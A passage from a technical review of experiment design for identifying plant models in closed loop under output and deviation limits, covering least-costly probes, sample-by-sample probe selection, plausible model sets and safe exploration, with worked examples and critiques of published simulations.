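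The experimental data define a region of models that contains the true plant with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The accuracy requirement is that the new controller must meet its specification for every model in that region. A longer experiment or a stronger test signal shrinks the region until this condition holds.

The cost of the experiment is

J = α_y × (average power of δ) + α_u × (average power of the change in the plant's input),

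where δ is the output deviation and the engineer chooses the weights α_y and α_u. With G for the plant, K for the existing controller and Φ(ω) for the probe's power spectrum, this becomes

J = (1/2π) ∫ [ α_y |G/(1+GK)|² + α_u |1/(1+GK)|² ] Φ(ω) dω,

taken over all frequencies from −π to π. The term that multiplies α_y contains the load sensitivity. Both J and the information from the experiment are linear in Φ, so a computer can find the best spectrum reliably once the engineer has restricted it to a finite number of adjustable terms.

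The weights on output deviation and input change can determine which signal disturbs the system less. In the running example, the fast binary probe gives the deviation an average power of 0.33 D² and the change in input 1.21 D². Holding each probe value for four samples changes these to 0.69 D² and 0.59 D². With equal weights, the slower probe has the lower total, 1.28 D² against 1.55 D². If only the output matters, the slower probe's total is about twice that of the fast one.

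Bombois and colleagues tested the method on a simulated plant with six coefficients. They compared the optimised probe with white noise, which has a flat spectrum, made just strong enough to give the same accuracy. In experiments of between 500 and 4,500 samples, the optimised probe disturbed the plant two to three times less. Longer experiments needed weaker probes, and with 4,901 samples, normal operation alone could give the required accuracy. This was because the existing controller was complex enough to make data from normal operation informative, which many simple controllers are not.

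Narasimhan and Bombois added a limit on move size for the same plant, with 500 samples and equal weights.

| Probe | Variance of the move size | Cost J |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | – | 22 |
| Optimised, no limit on moves | about 2.7 | 10 |
| Optimised, moderate limit | 1 | 14 |
| Optimised, tightest feasible limit | 0.45 | 20 |

Smoother inputs have less power at high frequencies, so they must provide more of the information at low frequencies, where they move the output more. An operator who makes the input as smooth as possible to protect the valves loses most of the reduction in output movement relative to white noise.

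A live controller can reduce the probing needed. *Least Disturbing Closed-Loop Identification Experiment for Control* (Bombois, Scorletti and Van den Hof, 2005) shows that, for some common model classes, the probe has to move the plant's input less in closed loop than in an open-loop test of the same length. This is because the controller turns noise into input movements, which also carry information about the plant.

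None of these criteria limits a single sample. J measures average power, and Narasimhan and Bombois constrain the variance of the moves. The engineer still has to run a least-costly probe through the load sensitivity and scale it down if the resulting peak exceeds the deviation limit. The smaller probe yields less information, so the experiment has to last longer.

### Output limits in the time domain

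Designing the probe as a list of values instead of a spectrum makes peak limits easy to write down, because they apply directly to each sample of the input and output. However, the optimisation becomes much harder because the information is a quadratic function of the input. Even with one unknown parameter, the design problem for a signal of n samples can have 2ⁿ local optima.

Manchester (2010), in *Input Design for System Identification via Convex Relaxation*, replaces this problem with an easier one. The products of all pairs of input values form a matrix U, and the information is linear in U. The problem is hard because U must come from a single signal. Without that requirement, the problem is *convex*, so every local optimum is global, and its solution gives an upper bound on the information that any permitted signal could provide. To recover an actual signal, Manchester draws random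 sequences whose correlations follow the optimal U, keeps only their signs, and selects the most informative of the resulting binary signals. When the only limit is on the input's amplitude, the true optimum is at least 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the upper bound, and the random signals reach the same fraction on average.

Manchester's example used a lightly damped plant and 100 input samples limited to ±1. The best signal reached 85 per cent of the upper bound. In 500 simulated experiments with this signal, estimates of a coefficient of −1.8 had a standard deviation of 0.0017. With a pseudo-random binary signal of the same amplitude, the estimates averaged −1.50 with a standard deviation of 0.79. The comparison is less favourable than it looks for a plant in service, because the example had no output limit and an input concentrated at the frequencies where a plant responds most also moves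 its output most.

The method can also handle output limits, but its 64 per cent guarantee then no longer holds. Manchester scales the recovered signal until it satisfies every limit and reports that this works well in practice. The output is calculated as the noise-free response of the nominal model, and Manchester recommends using a more conservative limit if the real limit is strict.

Ebadat, Wahlberg and colleagues (2014), in *Applications Oriented Input Design in Time-Domain Through Cyclic Methods*, look for the shortest experiment that gives the required accuracy within input and output limits. They acknowledge the same weakness, and its size is clear in their first example, where the output limit is 5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Whenever the noise-free output is at the limit, the measured output exceeds it half the time.

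These designs also assume that the input is independent of the noise, as in an open-loop test. In a loop with a live controller, the engineer has to compute the output movement from the load sensitivity and recompute the information the data will contain. A deviation limit is easier to handle here than an output limit because the deviation contains no noise. For a linear loop, the only error in a noise-free calculation of the deviation comes from the model.

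Hägg and colleagues account for model error by randomly sampling many plant models from the region that the data support, along with many possible values of the plant's current state. Each combination sets an upper and lower limit on the next input, and they keep the tightest limits. The input must then approximate a desired pattern of correlations within those limits. As data arrive, the method re-estimates the plant and the region shrinks.

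Hägg and colleagues tested the method on a laboratory rig in which a pump fills an upper tank that drains into a lower one. The levels could deviate by up to 1.5 cm in the upper tank and 0.5 cm in the lower. The test ran for 600 samples, one per second, and the test signal grew as the model improved. Its final variance was 2.9, against a target of 3.0. All measurements stayed within the limits except two, near sample 560. They suggest that the linear model's gain was wrong so far from its operating point, though they can't rule out that the measurement crossed the limit while the actual water level did not. By then the estimated model uncertainty was low and the method was operating close to the limits, where even a small error could push a level past them.

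### A good signal requires the model it is meant to produce

Every design in this section uses the plant's coefficients. The best holding time for a binary probe depends on how quickly the effect of past inputs fades in the loop, and the formula for J contains G. Ebadat and colleagues use the true coefficients in their simulations and state that in practice an initial estimate has to replace them.

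A wrong estimate can also make the probe unsafe, though some patterns are less sensitive to the error. For the uncertain plant described earlier, a deviation limit of 0.1 allowed an amplitude of only 0.047 when the probe could follow any pattern. A slowly introduced sinusoid with a period of 12 samples can have an amplitude of 0.085 over the same range of plants, because it has no power at the low frequencies where the worst plant responds most.

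One way to handle the circularity is to design for many plausible plants at once. In the example where normal operation sufficed, Bombois and colleagues drew 46 plants from the uncertainty of an earlier estimate and computed the record length each one needed. The longest was 5,897 samples, so allowing for a poor initial estimate added about a fifth to the 4,901.

The more common solution is to run a cautious first test and then redesign the signal. Narasimhan and Bombois suggest a short experiment with white noise, used only to get the estimates needed for the real design. When the plant has a deviation limit, this first signal has to stay within the limit for every plant model that the engineer has not ruled out.

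In the running example, the engineer could start with a fast binary probe of 0.047 for 400 samples, a little over three hours. If the true plant is the nominal one, the standard errors are then 0.032 for b and 0.034 for the loop's own factor, a − 0.8b. Setting each value two standard errors above its estimate gives a peak gain of 1.31 instead of 2.14. The deviation limit of 0.1 now allows a probe of 0.077, at roughly 95 per cent confidence. Each further sample gives about 2.7 times as much information about b as before, and the engineer can also choose a better holding time.

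## Designing the probe one sample at a time

Redesigning the probe signal after a cautious first test improves it once. The redesign can also happen after every sample, so that each probe value depends on all the data recorded so far. Hägg and colleagues generated the pump voltage for their water tanks this way, and *Online design of experiments by active learning for nonlinear system identification* (2025) does the same for nonlinear plants with limits on the input and output.

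A common way to choose each value is *certainty equivalence*, which means computing the next input as if the latest estimate were the true plant. Gerencsér, Hjalmarsson and Huang (2016), in *Adaptive Input Design for LTI Systems*, proved that under their conditions the model becomes, in the long run, as accurate as one from an experiment designed with full knowledge of the plant. However, their proof covers a stable plant without feedback, places no limit on the output, and holds only as the number of samples grows without bound.

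Hu and colleagues apply certainty equivalence to a loop whose controller keeps running, and they add the deviation limit. The formula for the next probe value comes from the first version of their work, *Closed-Form Input Design for Identification under Output Feedback with Perturbation Constraints* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025). In the later version, they also cover input delays, analyze when the limit can be kept, and look more closely at the first samples after probing begins.

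### The calculation at each sample

When a measurement arrives, the algorithm updates the model's parameter estimates by the *recursive prediction error method*. It compares the measured output with the output the old estimates predicted, and shifts the estimates in the direction that would have reduced the error. An ARMAX model also includes past noise, which can't be measured, so the algorithm uses its past prediction errors instead. It also keeps a matrix R, which describes how uncertain each estimate still is and how the errors in different estimates are related.

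The updated coefficients and the known controller give the impulse response g₁, g₂, … of the load sensitivity. The next deviation is then

δ(t+1) = g₁d(t) + h(t), where h(t) = g₂d(t−1) + g₃d(t−2) + …

Past probes determine h(t), so the algorithm can choose only the first term. It recomputes h(t) from the stored probe values at each step, so a better model also corrects the estimated effect of earlier probes.

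Let Δ be the deviation limit and D the largest probe the operator allows. Keeping δ(t+1) between −Δ and Δ means keeping the probe between

(−Δ − h)/g₁ and (Δ − h)/g₁,

with the two ends swapped if g₁ is negative. The algorithm cuts this interval off at −D and D, and then applies whichever end will reduce the uncertainty of the estimates more.

Hu and colleagues' procedure uses only sums and products. It chooses the most informative next sample each time, but these choices may not produce the most informative experiment. Liu and Khosravi's scheme plans several samples ahead, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every sample.

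### Why the best probe is always at an end

Let ψ be the vector that states how strongly the next prediction depends on each coefficient. A sample is most informative if ψ is large in a direction in which the estimates are still uncertain, and the quantity

I = ψᵀRψ

measures this. Hu and colleagues consider two scores for the uncertainty that will remain after the next sample. One is the determinant of the estimated error covariance, whose square root is proportional to the volume of the confidence region. The other is a weighted trace, which measures how much the sample improves on the present estimates. The determinant equals its present value divided by 1 + I, and the trace equals a constant plus 1/(1 + I). Both are lowest when I is highest, so the two scores lead to the same probe.

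The probe enters only one entry of ψ, the one that belongs to the plant's latest input. Multiplying out gives

I = R₁₁(d − d₀)² + constant,

where R₁₁ is positive and d₀ depends only on data that the algorithm already has. Plotted against d, this is a parabola that opens upwards. The probe d₀ is the least informative choice, and I grows with the distance from it on either side. The most informative probe in an interval is therefore the end farther from d₀. To find it, the algorithm compares d₀ with the midpoint of the interval, and takes the lower end if d₀ is above the midpoint and the upper end otherwise.

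In the running example, with ỹ for the actual output y + δ, the least informative probe is

d₀ = ỹ(t) × (sum of past ỹd) / (sum of past ỹ²).

The past relation between output and probe would predict this probe, so a sample taken there adds little new information to the record.

### Three steps on the running example

Suppose the cooling loop has run for 200 samples without a probe, and the estimates are exact. The deviation limit is 0.1 and the probe limit is 0.3. Since each deviation is half the previous one plus half the probe, h(t) is 0.5 δ(t).

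| t | Deviation δ(t) | Part already fixed, h(t) | Admissible probes | Probe chosen | Next deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.3 to 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

At t = 0 the record contains no probes, so d₀ is zero and both ends are equally informative. The rule takes the upper one. During the next two steps, d₀ stays close to zero because the 200 earlier samples dominate the sums. The more informative end is then the larger probe, which pushes the output back across its set-point.

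The peak-gain bound, which covers every probe pattern, allows an amplitude of only 0.1 in the same loop. The sample-by-sample interval depends on the probes that the algorithm has applied. When the deviation is at its limit, the interval permits a probe of 0.1 outwards or 0.3 inwards.

Alternating between −0.3 and 0.3 eventually stops being the best choice. If it continued, the probe would always be −3 times the deviation, and it would be hard to separate their effects in the data. After roughly a dozen alternations, d₀ has moved so far that a probe of 0.1, which holds the deviation at 0.1 for another sample, becomes more informative than −0.3. From then on the algorithm mixes the two moves. Hu and colleagues likewise observed in their simulations that the deviation is essentially a binary signal whenever its limit is active.

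A deviation that jumps at random between −0.1 and 0.1 is a reasonable stand-in for this mixture. The table compares it with random binary probes whose amplitude comes from the peak-gain bound. The last two columns give standard errors after 100 samples with noise of standard deviation 0.03, as before.

| Signal | Average power of the deviation | Error in a | Error in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary probe of 0.1, new value at each sample | 0.0033 | 0.051 | 0.030 |
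| Binary probe of 0.1, each value held for 4 samples | 0.0069 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| Deviation switching at random between −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.038 | 0.015 |

The switching deviation halves the error in b, and its joint confidence region for the two coefficients has about a third the area of the others. But the held binary probe gives a slightly better estimate of a, because the algorithm minimises the joint uncertainty rather than the error in either coefficient alone.

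The improvement comes from using the whole allowance all the time, which disturbs the plant more. The deviation has up to three times the average power. When the probe jumps to −0.3 while the output is 0.1 too high, the controller adds −0.08, so the plant's input moves by 0.38 from where it would have been. With the fixed amplitude of 0.1, it never moves by more than 0.18. An operator worried about valve wear needs a lower probe limit.

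### When no probe is admissible

The interval keeps the next deviation within the limit, but not necessarily later ones. A plant that responds slowly and then overshoots can be within the limit at one sample and exceed it at the next, whatever probe is applied. The deviation limit is *recursively feasible* if a deviation within the limit always leaves an admissible probe for the next step.

Hu and colleagues derive a sufficient condition by splitting the part already fixed into a fraction v of the present deviation and a remainder:

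h(t) = v δ(t) + (g₂ − vg₁)d(t−1) + (g₃ − vg₂)d(t−2) + …

The present deviation is at most Δ and past probes were at most D, so h(t) cannot exceed vΔ + D(|g₂ − vg₁| + |g₃ − vg₂| + …). The next probe can offset up to |g₁|D of this. An admissible probe therefore exists whenever

Δ ≥ D × (|g₂ − vg₁| + |g₃ − vg₂| + … − |g₁|) / (1 − v).

This works for any v with 0 ≤ v < 1, and the engineer can use the value that gives the lowest threshold. Hu and colleagues define ν as the lowest value of the factor after D, or zero if that value is negative. In the running example, each term of the impulse response is half the previous one, so v = 0.5 removes the whole remainder. This makes ν zero, and any deviation limit is recursively feasible.

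Setting v = 0 quickly shows that ν is at most the peak gain minus twice the first term. For the cooling controller that also acts on the accumulated error, the peak gain was 1.3 and the first term 0.5, so ν is at most 0.3. With probes of up to 0.3, any deviation limit of at least 0.09 is recursively feasible.

One of the plants that Hu and colleagues simulated has a response that tends to oscillate. Its ν is about 5.14, and with a probe limit of 0.05 the condition guarantees feasibility only for deviation limits above 0.26. The controller in that loop is very weak, so over a few samples the deviation nearly follows

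δ(t+1) = 1.5 δ(t) − 0.7 δ(t−1) + 0.5 d(t) + 0.1 d(t−1).

Suppose the deviation limit is 0.1 and a steady probe of −0.033 has brought the deviation to −0.1. Three probes of 0.05 then move it to −0.058, 0.013 and 0.090. All of these are within the limit, but the output is now rising so fast that even a probe of −0.05 would let the next deviation reach 0.106, which is over the limit.

When this happens, Hu and colleagues set the probe to zero. Since the loop is stable, the deviation then decays and an admissible probe exists again after a finite time. In this example, however, a zero probe lets the deviation rise to 0.131 and then 0.133 before an admissible probe exists again, whereas a probe of −0.05 would have limited the violation to a single sample at 0.106.

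Looking further ahead would avoid the problem. The algorithm of Hägg and colleagues can check the output over several future samples, assuming that the input returns to zero after the next sample. This check would have cut the last of the three upward probes from 0.05 to 0.014, and switching off the probe after that would have kept the deviation within 0.1.

The condition also has a practical weakness because it requires the true plant's impulse response, which an engineer who is still identifying the plant can only estimate. Hu and colleagues computed ν from the true coefficients of their simulated systems. Lowering the probe limit helps in any case. For the oscillating plant, a deviation limit of 0.1 is recursively feasible if the probe never exceeds 0.019.

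### Delays between input and output

If the input takes n extra samples to reach the output, the current probe sample first affects δ(t+n+1). The algorithm then applies the same calculation to that deviation, with the first non-zero term of the impulse response in place of g₁.

The engineer often doesn't know the delay, so Hu and colleagues give the model more input coefficients than it needs and look for a run of very small ones at the beginning, which indicates a delay. This step can undermine the limit, because if the algorithm underestimates the delay, it divides the remaining allowance by a coefficient that is really zero. If it estimates that coefficient as 0.01, an allowance of 0.1 becomes a probe interval of −10 to 10, and only the probe limit still restrains the experiment.

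A delay also means the algorithm takes longer to correct any other mistake. With three extra samples of delay, it has applied four probes before the response to the first arrives. Hu and colleagues expected larger deviations at the start of such experiments and found them in their simulations.

### What the simulations found

The first simulated plant has three coefficients in A, three in B and one in C. A PI controller, which acts on the present and accumulated error, holds the plant's output at a set-point of 1, so deviations can be read as fractions of the set-point. The loop runs at 100 samples per second, the noise e has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the probe limit is 0.3. Hu and colleagues made an initial estimate from 200 samples without probing, then ran the design with deviation limits of 0.04 and above and averaged the results over 100 simulated runs.

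The designs were compared with using no probe and with a pseudo-random binary signal that ignores the deviation limit. Without a probe, the estimates improved very slowly, if at all. Looser deviation limits made the estimates converge faster, and the binary signal gave roughly the best accuracy available. With it, the deviation often exceeded 25 per cent of the set-point, while the mean deviation under the limited designs settled below their limits.

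Hu and colleagues originally concluded that the method accurately constrains the deviation to the chosen level, but in the later version they say only that it steers the deviation towards the limit. The violations during the first samples were larger with a deviation limit of 0.12 than with 0.20. At 0.20, most of the restraint comes from the probe limit, which doesn't depend on the model. At 0.12, the deviation limit is active more often, and at the start the algorithm computes it from poor estimates.

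The comparison with the binary signal probably overstates the advantage of the design. The plant's first response to a probe of amplitude 0.3 is 0.17, and the effects of earlier probes add to or subtract from this. Any randomly switching probe of this amplitude therefore gives a mean deviation of about 0.17, though the deviation in a single run can reach about 0.27. The designed probe could use the same amplitude, and its mean deviation stayed close to 0.16 even with no deviation limit. The first version instead attributes this to the loop suppressing the designed signal.

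The large swings in the binary signal's curve suggest that all 100 runs used the same sequence, so its peaks coincided and remained in the average. The designed probe depends on the noise, so it differs from run to run, and its peaks fall at different times and average out. Plotting the largest deviation in each run would have made the comparison fair.

Hu and colleagues also plot the final model error against the deviation, and find that the design matches the accuracy of the binary signal with much smaller deviations. They measure the deviation only over the last second of each experiment, which leaves out the early violations. They do not compare the design with a binary signal scaled down to respect the same deviation limit, which is the alternative an engineer would consider. The running example suggests that the design would still be more accurate, with about half the error in b.

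As the deviation limit tightened, the probe lost power, and more of what remained was at frequencies where the loop responds weakly. The first plant's load sensitivity peaks near 0 and 22 hertz, and the design shifted power away from both. The oscillating plant responds most strongly near 7 hertz and hardly at all above 20, so the probe could keep more power at high frequencies. Choosing one end of an interval at every sample produces such a spectrum during the experiment, whereas an engineer using a fixed design would have to compute it from a model beforehand.

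Another test of the design on the oscillating plant added three samples of delay. With that delay, the data are informative enough even without a probe because of the loop's structure, but probing within a deviation limit of 0.02 still made the estimates converge much faster.

### Errors in the model become errors in the limit

The algorithm computes the admissible interval from the estimated plant, so the deviation limit holds exactly only for that plant. Suppose the estimate of b in the running example is 0.25 when the true value is 0.5. The deviation limit of 0.1 then appears to allow a first probe of up to 0.4, which the probe limit reduces to 0.3. A probe of 0.3 moves the real plant by 0.15, which exceeds the deviation limit.

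A bad first estimate of b is quite likely in this loop because samples without a probe determine only a − 0.8b. The estimate of b therefore stays close to the engineer's initial value. If that value was zero, the algorithm treats every probe as harmless.

The first response corrects most of the error in the estimate of b. The output is 0.075 higher than the model predicted, which is 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. The standard error of b estimated from this one sample is 0.03/0.3 = 0.1. If the new estimate is exactly 0.5, the algorithm recalculates the deviation as 0.15 and restricts the next probe to between −0.3 and 0.05. A probe of −0.3 brings the deviation to −0.075, back within the limit.

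Smaller estimation errors last longer. If the estimate of b is 0.4 and a − 0.8b is correct, every calculated deviation is 80 per cent of the true one, so a calculated deviation of 0.1 is really 0.125. The design keeps moving the calculated deviation to its limit, so the true deviation exceeds the limit whenever the algorithm underestimates the response. If the estimation errors are symmetric, about half of all runs exceed the limit at any moment when it is active. After 100 samples, the standard error of b is about 3 per cent, and a typical violation has shrunk to 0.003.

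The published curves show the mean deviation, so violations in single runs aren't visible. Hu and colleagues don't report how often single runs exceed the limit or by how much. An operator needs both figures if a single sample can trigger the alarm.

The probe limit bounds the deviation however wrong the estimates are. If the true peak gain is 1, a probe limit of 0.3 keeps the deviation within 0.3 at all times. But that bound is three times the deviation limit, and the engineer needs some prior knowledge of the plant to know the peak gain.

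All the published tests of the method are simulations in which the plant is linear, does not change, and belongs to the class of models that the algorithm fits. The estimator would react slowly to a change late in the experiment, because its *forgetting factor*, which determines how quickly old data lose their weight, gives it an effective memory of 50 samples at first, but about 370 after 1,000 samples and far more after that. If a filter clogged at that stage, the algorithm would for a long time enforce the limit using a model fitted mostly to data from before the clog.

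Hägg and colleagues rely less on a single estimate by applying the tightest limit over many plausible models. In the running example, if a − 0.8b is known to be 0.5 and b could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the first probe could be at most 0.14, and a probe of that size would move the true plant by 0.07.

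## Probing safely when the model is poor at the start

Certainty equivalence is least reliable at the start of an experiment, when the estimate is poor. A more cautious approach keeps a *plausible model set*, which contains every model that prior knowledge and the data have not yet ruled out at a chosen confidence. The operator allows only inputs that would keep the system within the limit under every model in the set. As data arrive, the set shrinks and the operator can allow larger inputs.

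The one-off interval bound described earlier used such a set but never updated it. In the running example, once ordinary records had fixed a − 0.8b at 0.5, the bound allowed a probe of 0.071 for a deviation limit of 0.1. The table shows what updating adds if the engineer applies a random binary probe and repeatedly resets the range of b to its estimate plus or minus two standard errors. In this example, the estimate of b stays at 0.5.

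| Samples so far | Plausible range of b | Largest safe probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.086 |
| 200 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.090 |
| 400 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.093 |

An exactly known plant would allow 0.1, so a little over three hours of probing recovers about three quarters of the loss.

This simple version has two weaknesses. Each new range has about a 5 per cent chance of missing the true b, so the chance that at least one range misses it grows with every update. A new estimate can also bring back models that an earlier range excluded, so inputs that were admissible at one sample may be inadmissible at the next.

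The first range has to be based on assumptions about the plant. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* that safe learning is impossible without any such assumptions because, for any starting point, some conceivable plant would leave the permitted region.

### A ball of actions around a known safe one

In *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017) start from an action the operator knows to be safe. In a data centre, this could mean running the fans and the cooling water at high settings, which is expensive but keeps the air cold. They assume that this action, applied continuously, keeps the plant within its output limits and eventually brings it back from ordinary excursions. They then look for the largest ball around this action from which actions can be applied safely in any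 order.

Their plant model is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + noise, where x lists the state variables, such as temperatures, and u lists the inputs. The plausible set contains all models within a distance ε of the least-squares estimate, with

ε = σ √( d · q / (n λ) ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, d is the number of state variables, n is the number of samples, and q is the chi-squared quantile that sets the confidence level. λ measures how much the data vary in the direction of least variation. The formula comes from the large-sample behaviour of least squares, so it is least reliable when there are few samples.

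Checking only the next sample can miss a later violation. Lu and colleagues give an example in which the output has a limit of 1 and starts at 0.5, and an input of 1 first affects a second variable that has no limit. The output is 0.25 after one step but 1.125 after two, whatever the second input is. They therefore require every sequence of T actions from the ball to be safe under every model in the set.

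The state after 20 steps depends on the twentieth power of A, which makes the worst case hard to compute. Lu and colleagues derived a formula that bounds it, but the bound was too loose to be useful. Instead, they use a numerical search that alternates between changing the model and changing the actions to push the output as far as possible. They double the ball's radius until the search finds a violation, then narrow down the radius between the last two values. The search can get stuck at a local maximum and miss the true worst case, so a ball that passes is not proven safe. Ahmadi and colleagues criticise the method for this.

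Lu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated fan-and-coil cooling unit, using a modified model from a Google data centre. The model has five state variables, one of which has a limit, and two inputs, fan speed and water flow. Each step takes 30 seconds, and each sequence has 20 steps. In the first test, they centred the plausible set on the true model and varied the set's size. The safe ball shrank quickly as ε grew from zero. At a relative model error of 2.15 per cent, its radius was 0.24, while the safe action set each input to about 1.8. With any larger error, only the safe action remained.

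This sensitivity is partly due to the plant's slow response. The slowest mode in their model keeps 0.90 of its value at each step. In a single-state plant with that factor, a constant push accumulates over 20 steps to 8.8 times its one-step effect. If the factor could be as high as 0.9425, the push could accumulate to 12.1 times its one-step effect, so an error of 5 per cent in the factor raises the worst-case movement by 37 per cent.

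In the second test, the algorithm updated the model and the balls after every 100 sequences. One version explored a single ball, while the other also built new balls around actions on the surface of existing ones, up to a total of 14. The table gives the model errors after 20,000 samples.

| Exploration | Error bound ε | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Single ball | 0.0305 | 0.0075 |
| Up to 14 balls | 0.0224 | 0.0045 |

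The bounds are four to five times larger than the actual errors. With many balls, the bound corresponds to a relative error of 1.1 per cent, about half the level at which the safe ball disappeared in the first test. Reaching that bound took 166 hours of data, excluding the time needed to return the plant to the same starting state after each ten-minute sequence. Lu and colleagues point out that a data centre can explore on many cooling units at once, and that a good controller rarely needs an accurate model everywhere.

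The tests checked safety only *in expectation*, which ignores the noise. An expected temperature just below the limit passes this check, even though the measured temperature would exceed the limit almost half the time. The method also needs more than one safe action to start, because if both inputs stay fixed, λ is zero and there is no error bound. The algorithm therefore begins with a small ball of actions that the operator already considers safe, with a radius of 0.1 in the tests.

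### Resetting the plant between short runs

Probing is easier when the experimenter can stop the plant and restart it from a chosen state, because each run needs to be safe only until it ends. Ahmadi and colleagues study this case. Suppose a plant obeys x(t+1) = a x(t), with a between 0.8 and 1.1, and x must stay within 0.25 of zero. For a one-step run, any starting value up to 0.25/1.1 = 0.227 is safe for every plausible a. Without noise, one such run from a nonzero value determines a exactly. If a is 0.9, the experimenter then knows that every starting value up to 0.25 is safe.

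For linear plants with n state variables and no noise, an algorithm for one-step runs either recovers the exact model within n runs or proves that safe learning is impossible. With two-step runs, about n/2 runs are usually enough. A single run of unlimited length is also usually enough, but it requires every model in the initial set to be stable. Some of these results extend to bounded noise and to nonlinear plants.

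Liu and Khosravi object that an earlier version of this work requires repeated stops and guarantees safety for only a few steps. Later results extend the guarantee to runs of unlimited length, but the repeated stops remain a problem. A data centre can't reset its air to a chosen temperature every few minutes and start again, so the method suits a test rig better than a plant in service.

### Nested sets of impulse responses

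Liu and Khosravi keep the plant running and don't require an informative initial record. They use a *finite impulse response* model, in which the output depends only on the n most recent inputs:

y(t) = g₀u(t) + g₁u(t−1) + … + gₙ₋₁u(t−n+1) + w(t).

The g's are the first n terms of the plant's own impulse response, and w is Gaussian measurement noise of known variance. The output is linear in the unknown coefficients, so the worst case can be calculated from an exact formula without a search. However, this form can require many coefficients. The cooling plant in the running example has two coefficients in its ARMAX form, but without its controller its impulse response shrinks by only a tenth per sample, so capturing 99 per cent of it takes 44 coefficients.

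Before the experiment, the engineer states a *prior*, a Gaussian distribution that describes what the coefficients could be. Each measurement updates its mean m and covariance Σ by Bayes' rule. The plausible set is an ellipsoid around the mean, with a size β that determines the probability that it contains the true coefficients. If φ is the list of recent inputs, the largest output that any model in the ellipsoid predicts is

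|mᵀφ| + √(β φᵀΣφ),

and the scheme keeps this sum within the output limit. The first term is the predicted output and the second is an allowance for what the engineer doesn't yet know.

One of Liu and Khosravi's simulated plants has two coefficients, each with a prior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The input may not exceed 1 and the output may not exceed 4. For 99 per cent coverage, √β is 3.03. Holding the input at 1 gives a predicted output of 2 and an allowance for uncertainty of 2.57. Their sum, 4.57, is over the output limit, so a constant input could be at most 0.87. The true coefficients were 1.5 and 0.2, so a constant input of 1 would have produced an output of only 1.7.

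More coefficients make the allowance larger. With 44 of them, √β rises from 3.03 to 8.3 for the same coverage.

After each sample, the algorithm considers the largest ellipsoid of the new shape that fits entirely within the old one. If this ellipsoid is large enough for the required coverage, it replaces the old one. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps the old ellipsoid and waits for more data.

Suppose, for example, that a coefficient's plausible range is 0.3 to 0.7, and new data give an estimate of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.05. A range with 99 per cent coverage would extend 0.13 on either side of the estimate, but the old upper end is only 0.10 away, so the range stays as it was. Later data move the estimate to 0.55 and reduce the standard error to 0.04. The 99 per cent range now needs only 0.10 on either side, and the nearer end of the old range is 0.15 away, so the new range extends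 0.15 on either side of the estimate, from 0.40 to 0.70.

The upper end, which limits the input, hasn't moved even though the data would support 0.65. With several coefficients, the set usually shrinks more easily, because each sample narrows the ellipsoid in one direction and the next update can use the narrower ellipsoid when it narrows another direction.

The algorithm can allow a smaller chance of error at each update than at the last, such as 0.5 per cent, then 0.25 per cent and so on, which keeps the total below 1 per cent however long the experiment lasts. For a run of known length, Liu and Khosravi suggest a constant risk per update. These risks still add up, so with 20 updates at 1 per cent each, the guaranteed chance of avoiding any error is only 80 per cent.

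### A plan that can always be completed

At each sample, the algorithm plans several inputs ahead, applies the first and then plans again. Liu and Khosravi require each plan to end in a *terminal set*, a region with a known fallback rule. Without this requirement, a plan could be safe throughout but end in a position from which every further input breaks a limit. From any point in the region, the rule keeps the plant in the region and respects the input limit, and it keeps the output within its limit for every plausible model.

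Setting the input to zero is a valid fallback rule because, in a plant with a finite impulse response, each input stops affecting the output after n samples. The terminal set then consists of recent input histories whose remaining effects are safe.

Recursive feasibility holds because the model set can only shrink. At the next sample, the algorithm can always use the rest of the previous plan and add one input from the fallback rule. Those inputs were safe for every model in the old set, so they are safe for every model in the new one, which is a subset of it. This argument would fail if the set could also move. As the model set shrinks, the terminal set can grow, which gives later plans more freedom.

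### Why the scheme also needs a random probe

Liu and Khosravi's trade-off between control cost and information, described earlier, rewards exploration in proportion to the sum of the squared inputs. This favours large inputs over varied ones, so a constant input gets the same reward as one of equal size that changes sign at every sample. Their suggested weight on the reward also falls once any one combination of coefficients is well known, even if others remain unknown.

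They acknowledge that the inputs may never remove some of the uncertainty, so they add the small random probe mentioned earlier. The probe can be any bounded signal with independent values, zero mean and constant variance, such as a uniform draw between −0.01 and 0.01. They prove that the covariance Σ then shrinks to zero with probability one, however small the probe is.

The proof gives no useful indication of how soon this happens. If a probe of ±0.01 were the only source of variation in the running example, reducing the standard error of a coefficient to 0.02 would take about 67,500 samples, or more than three weeks. A probe ten times larger would take a hundredth of the time. The theorem also applies only to the covariance, but the size of the plausible set depends on β too. Because the algorithm takes the largest β that fits, the set can shrink much more slowly than the covariance.

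### Computation and simulated runs

The exploration reward makes the planning problem hard to solve when the control cost is the worst case over the ellipsoid. Liu and Khosravi replace it with a convex approximation that overstates the reward. In the test with two coefficients, this reduced the average computation time per solution from 26.64 seconds to 0.26 seconds. The approximation was poor at first, when exploration dominated the cost, and improved as the model did. The output limit remains a separate constraint, so the approximation doesn't weaken it.

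Even for a model with two coefficients, solving the original problem would barely fit within a 30-second sampling interval. Solving the approximate problem leaves ample time at that size, but solution times for larger models are not reported.

A second test used a longer impulse response, with a prior standard deviation of 8 for every coefficient, inputs of up to 5 and an output limit of 200. The target was a sine wave with an amplitude of 240, so following it exactly would have broken the limit. Liu and Khosravi did 200 runs of 200 samples each, with different noise in each run. The plausible set began to shrink noticeably once there were more samples than coefficients. The controller explored faster when it planned for the average cost than when it planned for the worst case.

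In the one run the paper shows, the output stayed within the limit of 200 even though the target was beyond it. The paper does not report how many of the other runs exceeded the limit, although counting violations would have been the most direct test of the guarantee.

### When the prior is wrong

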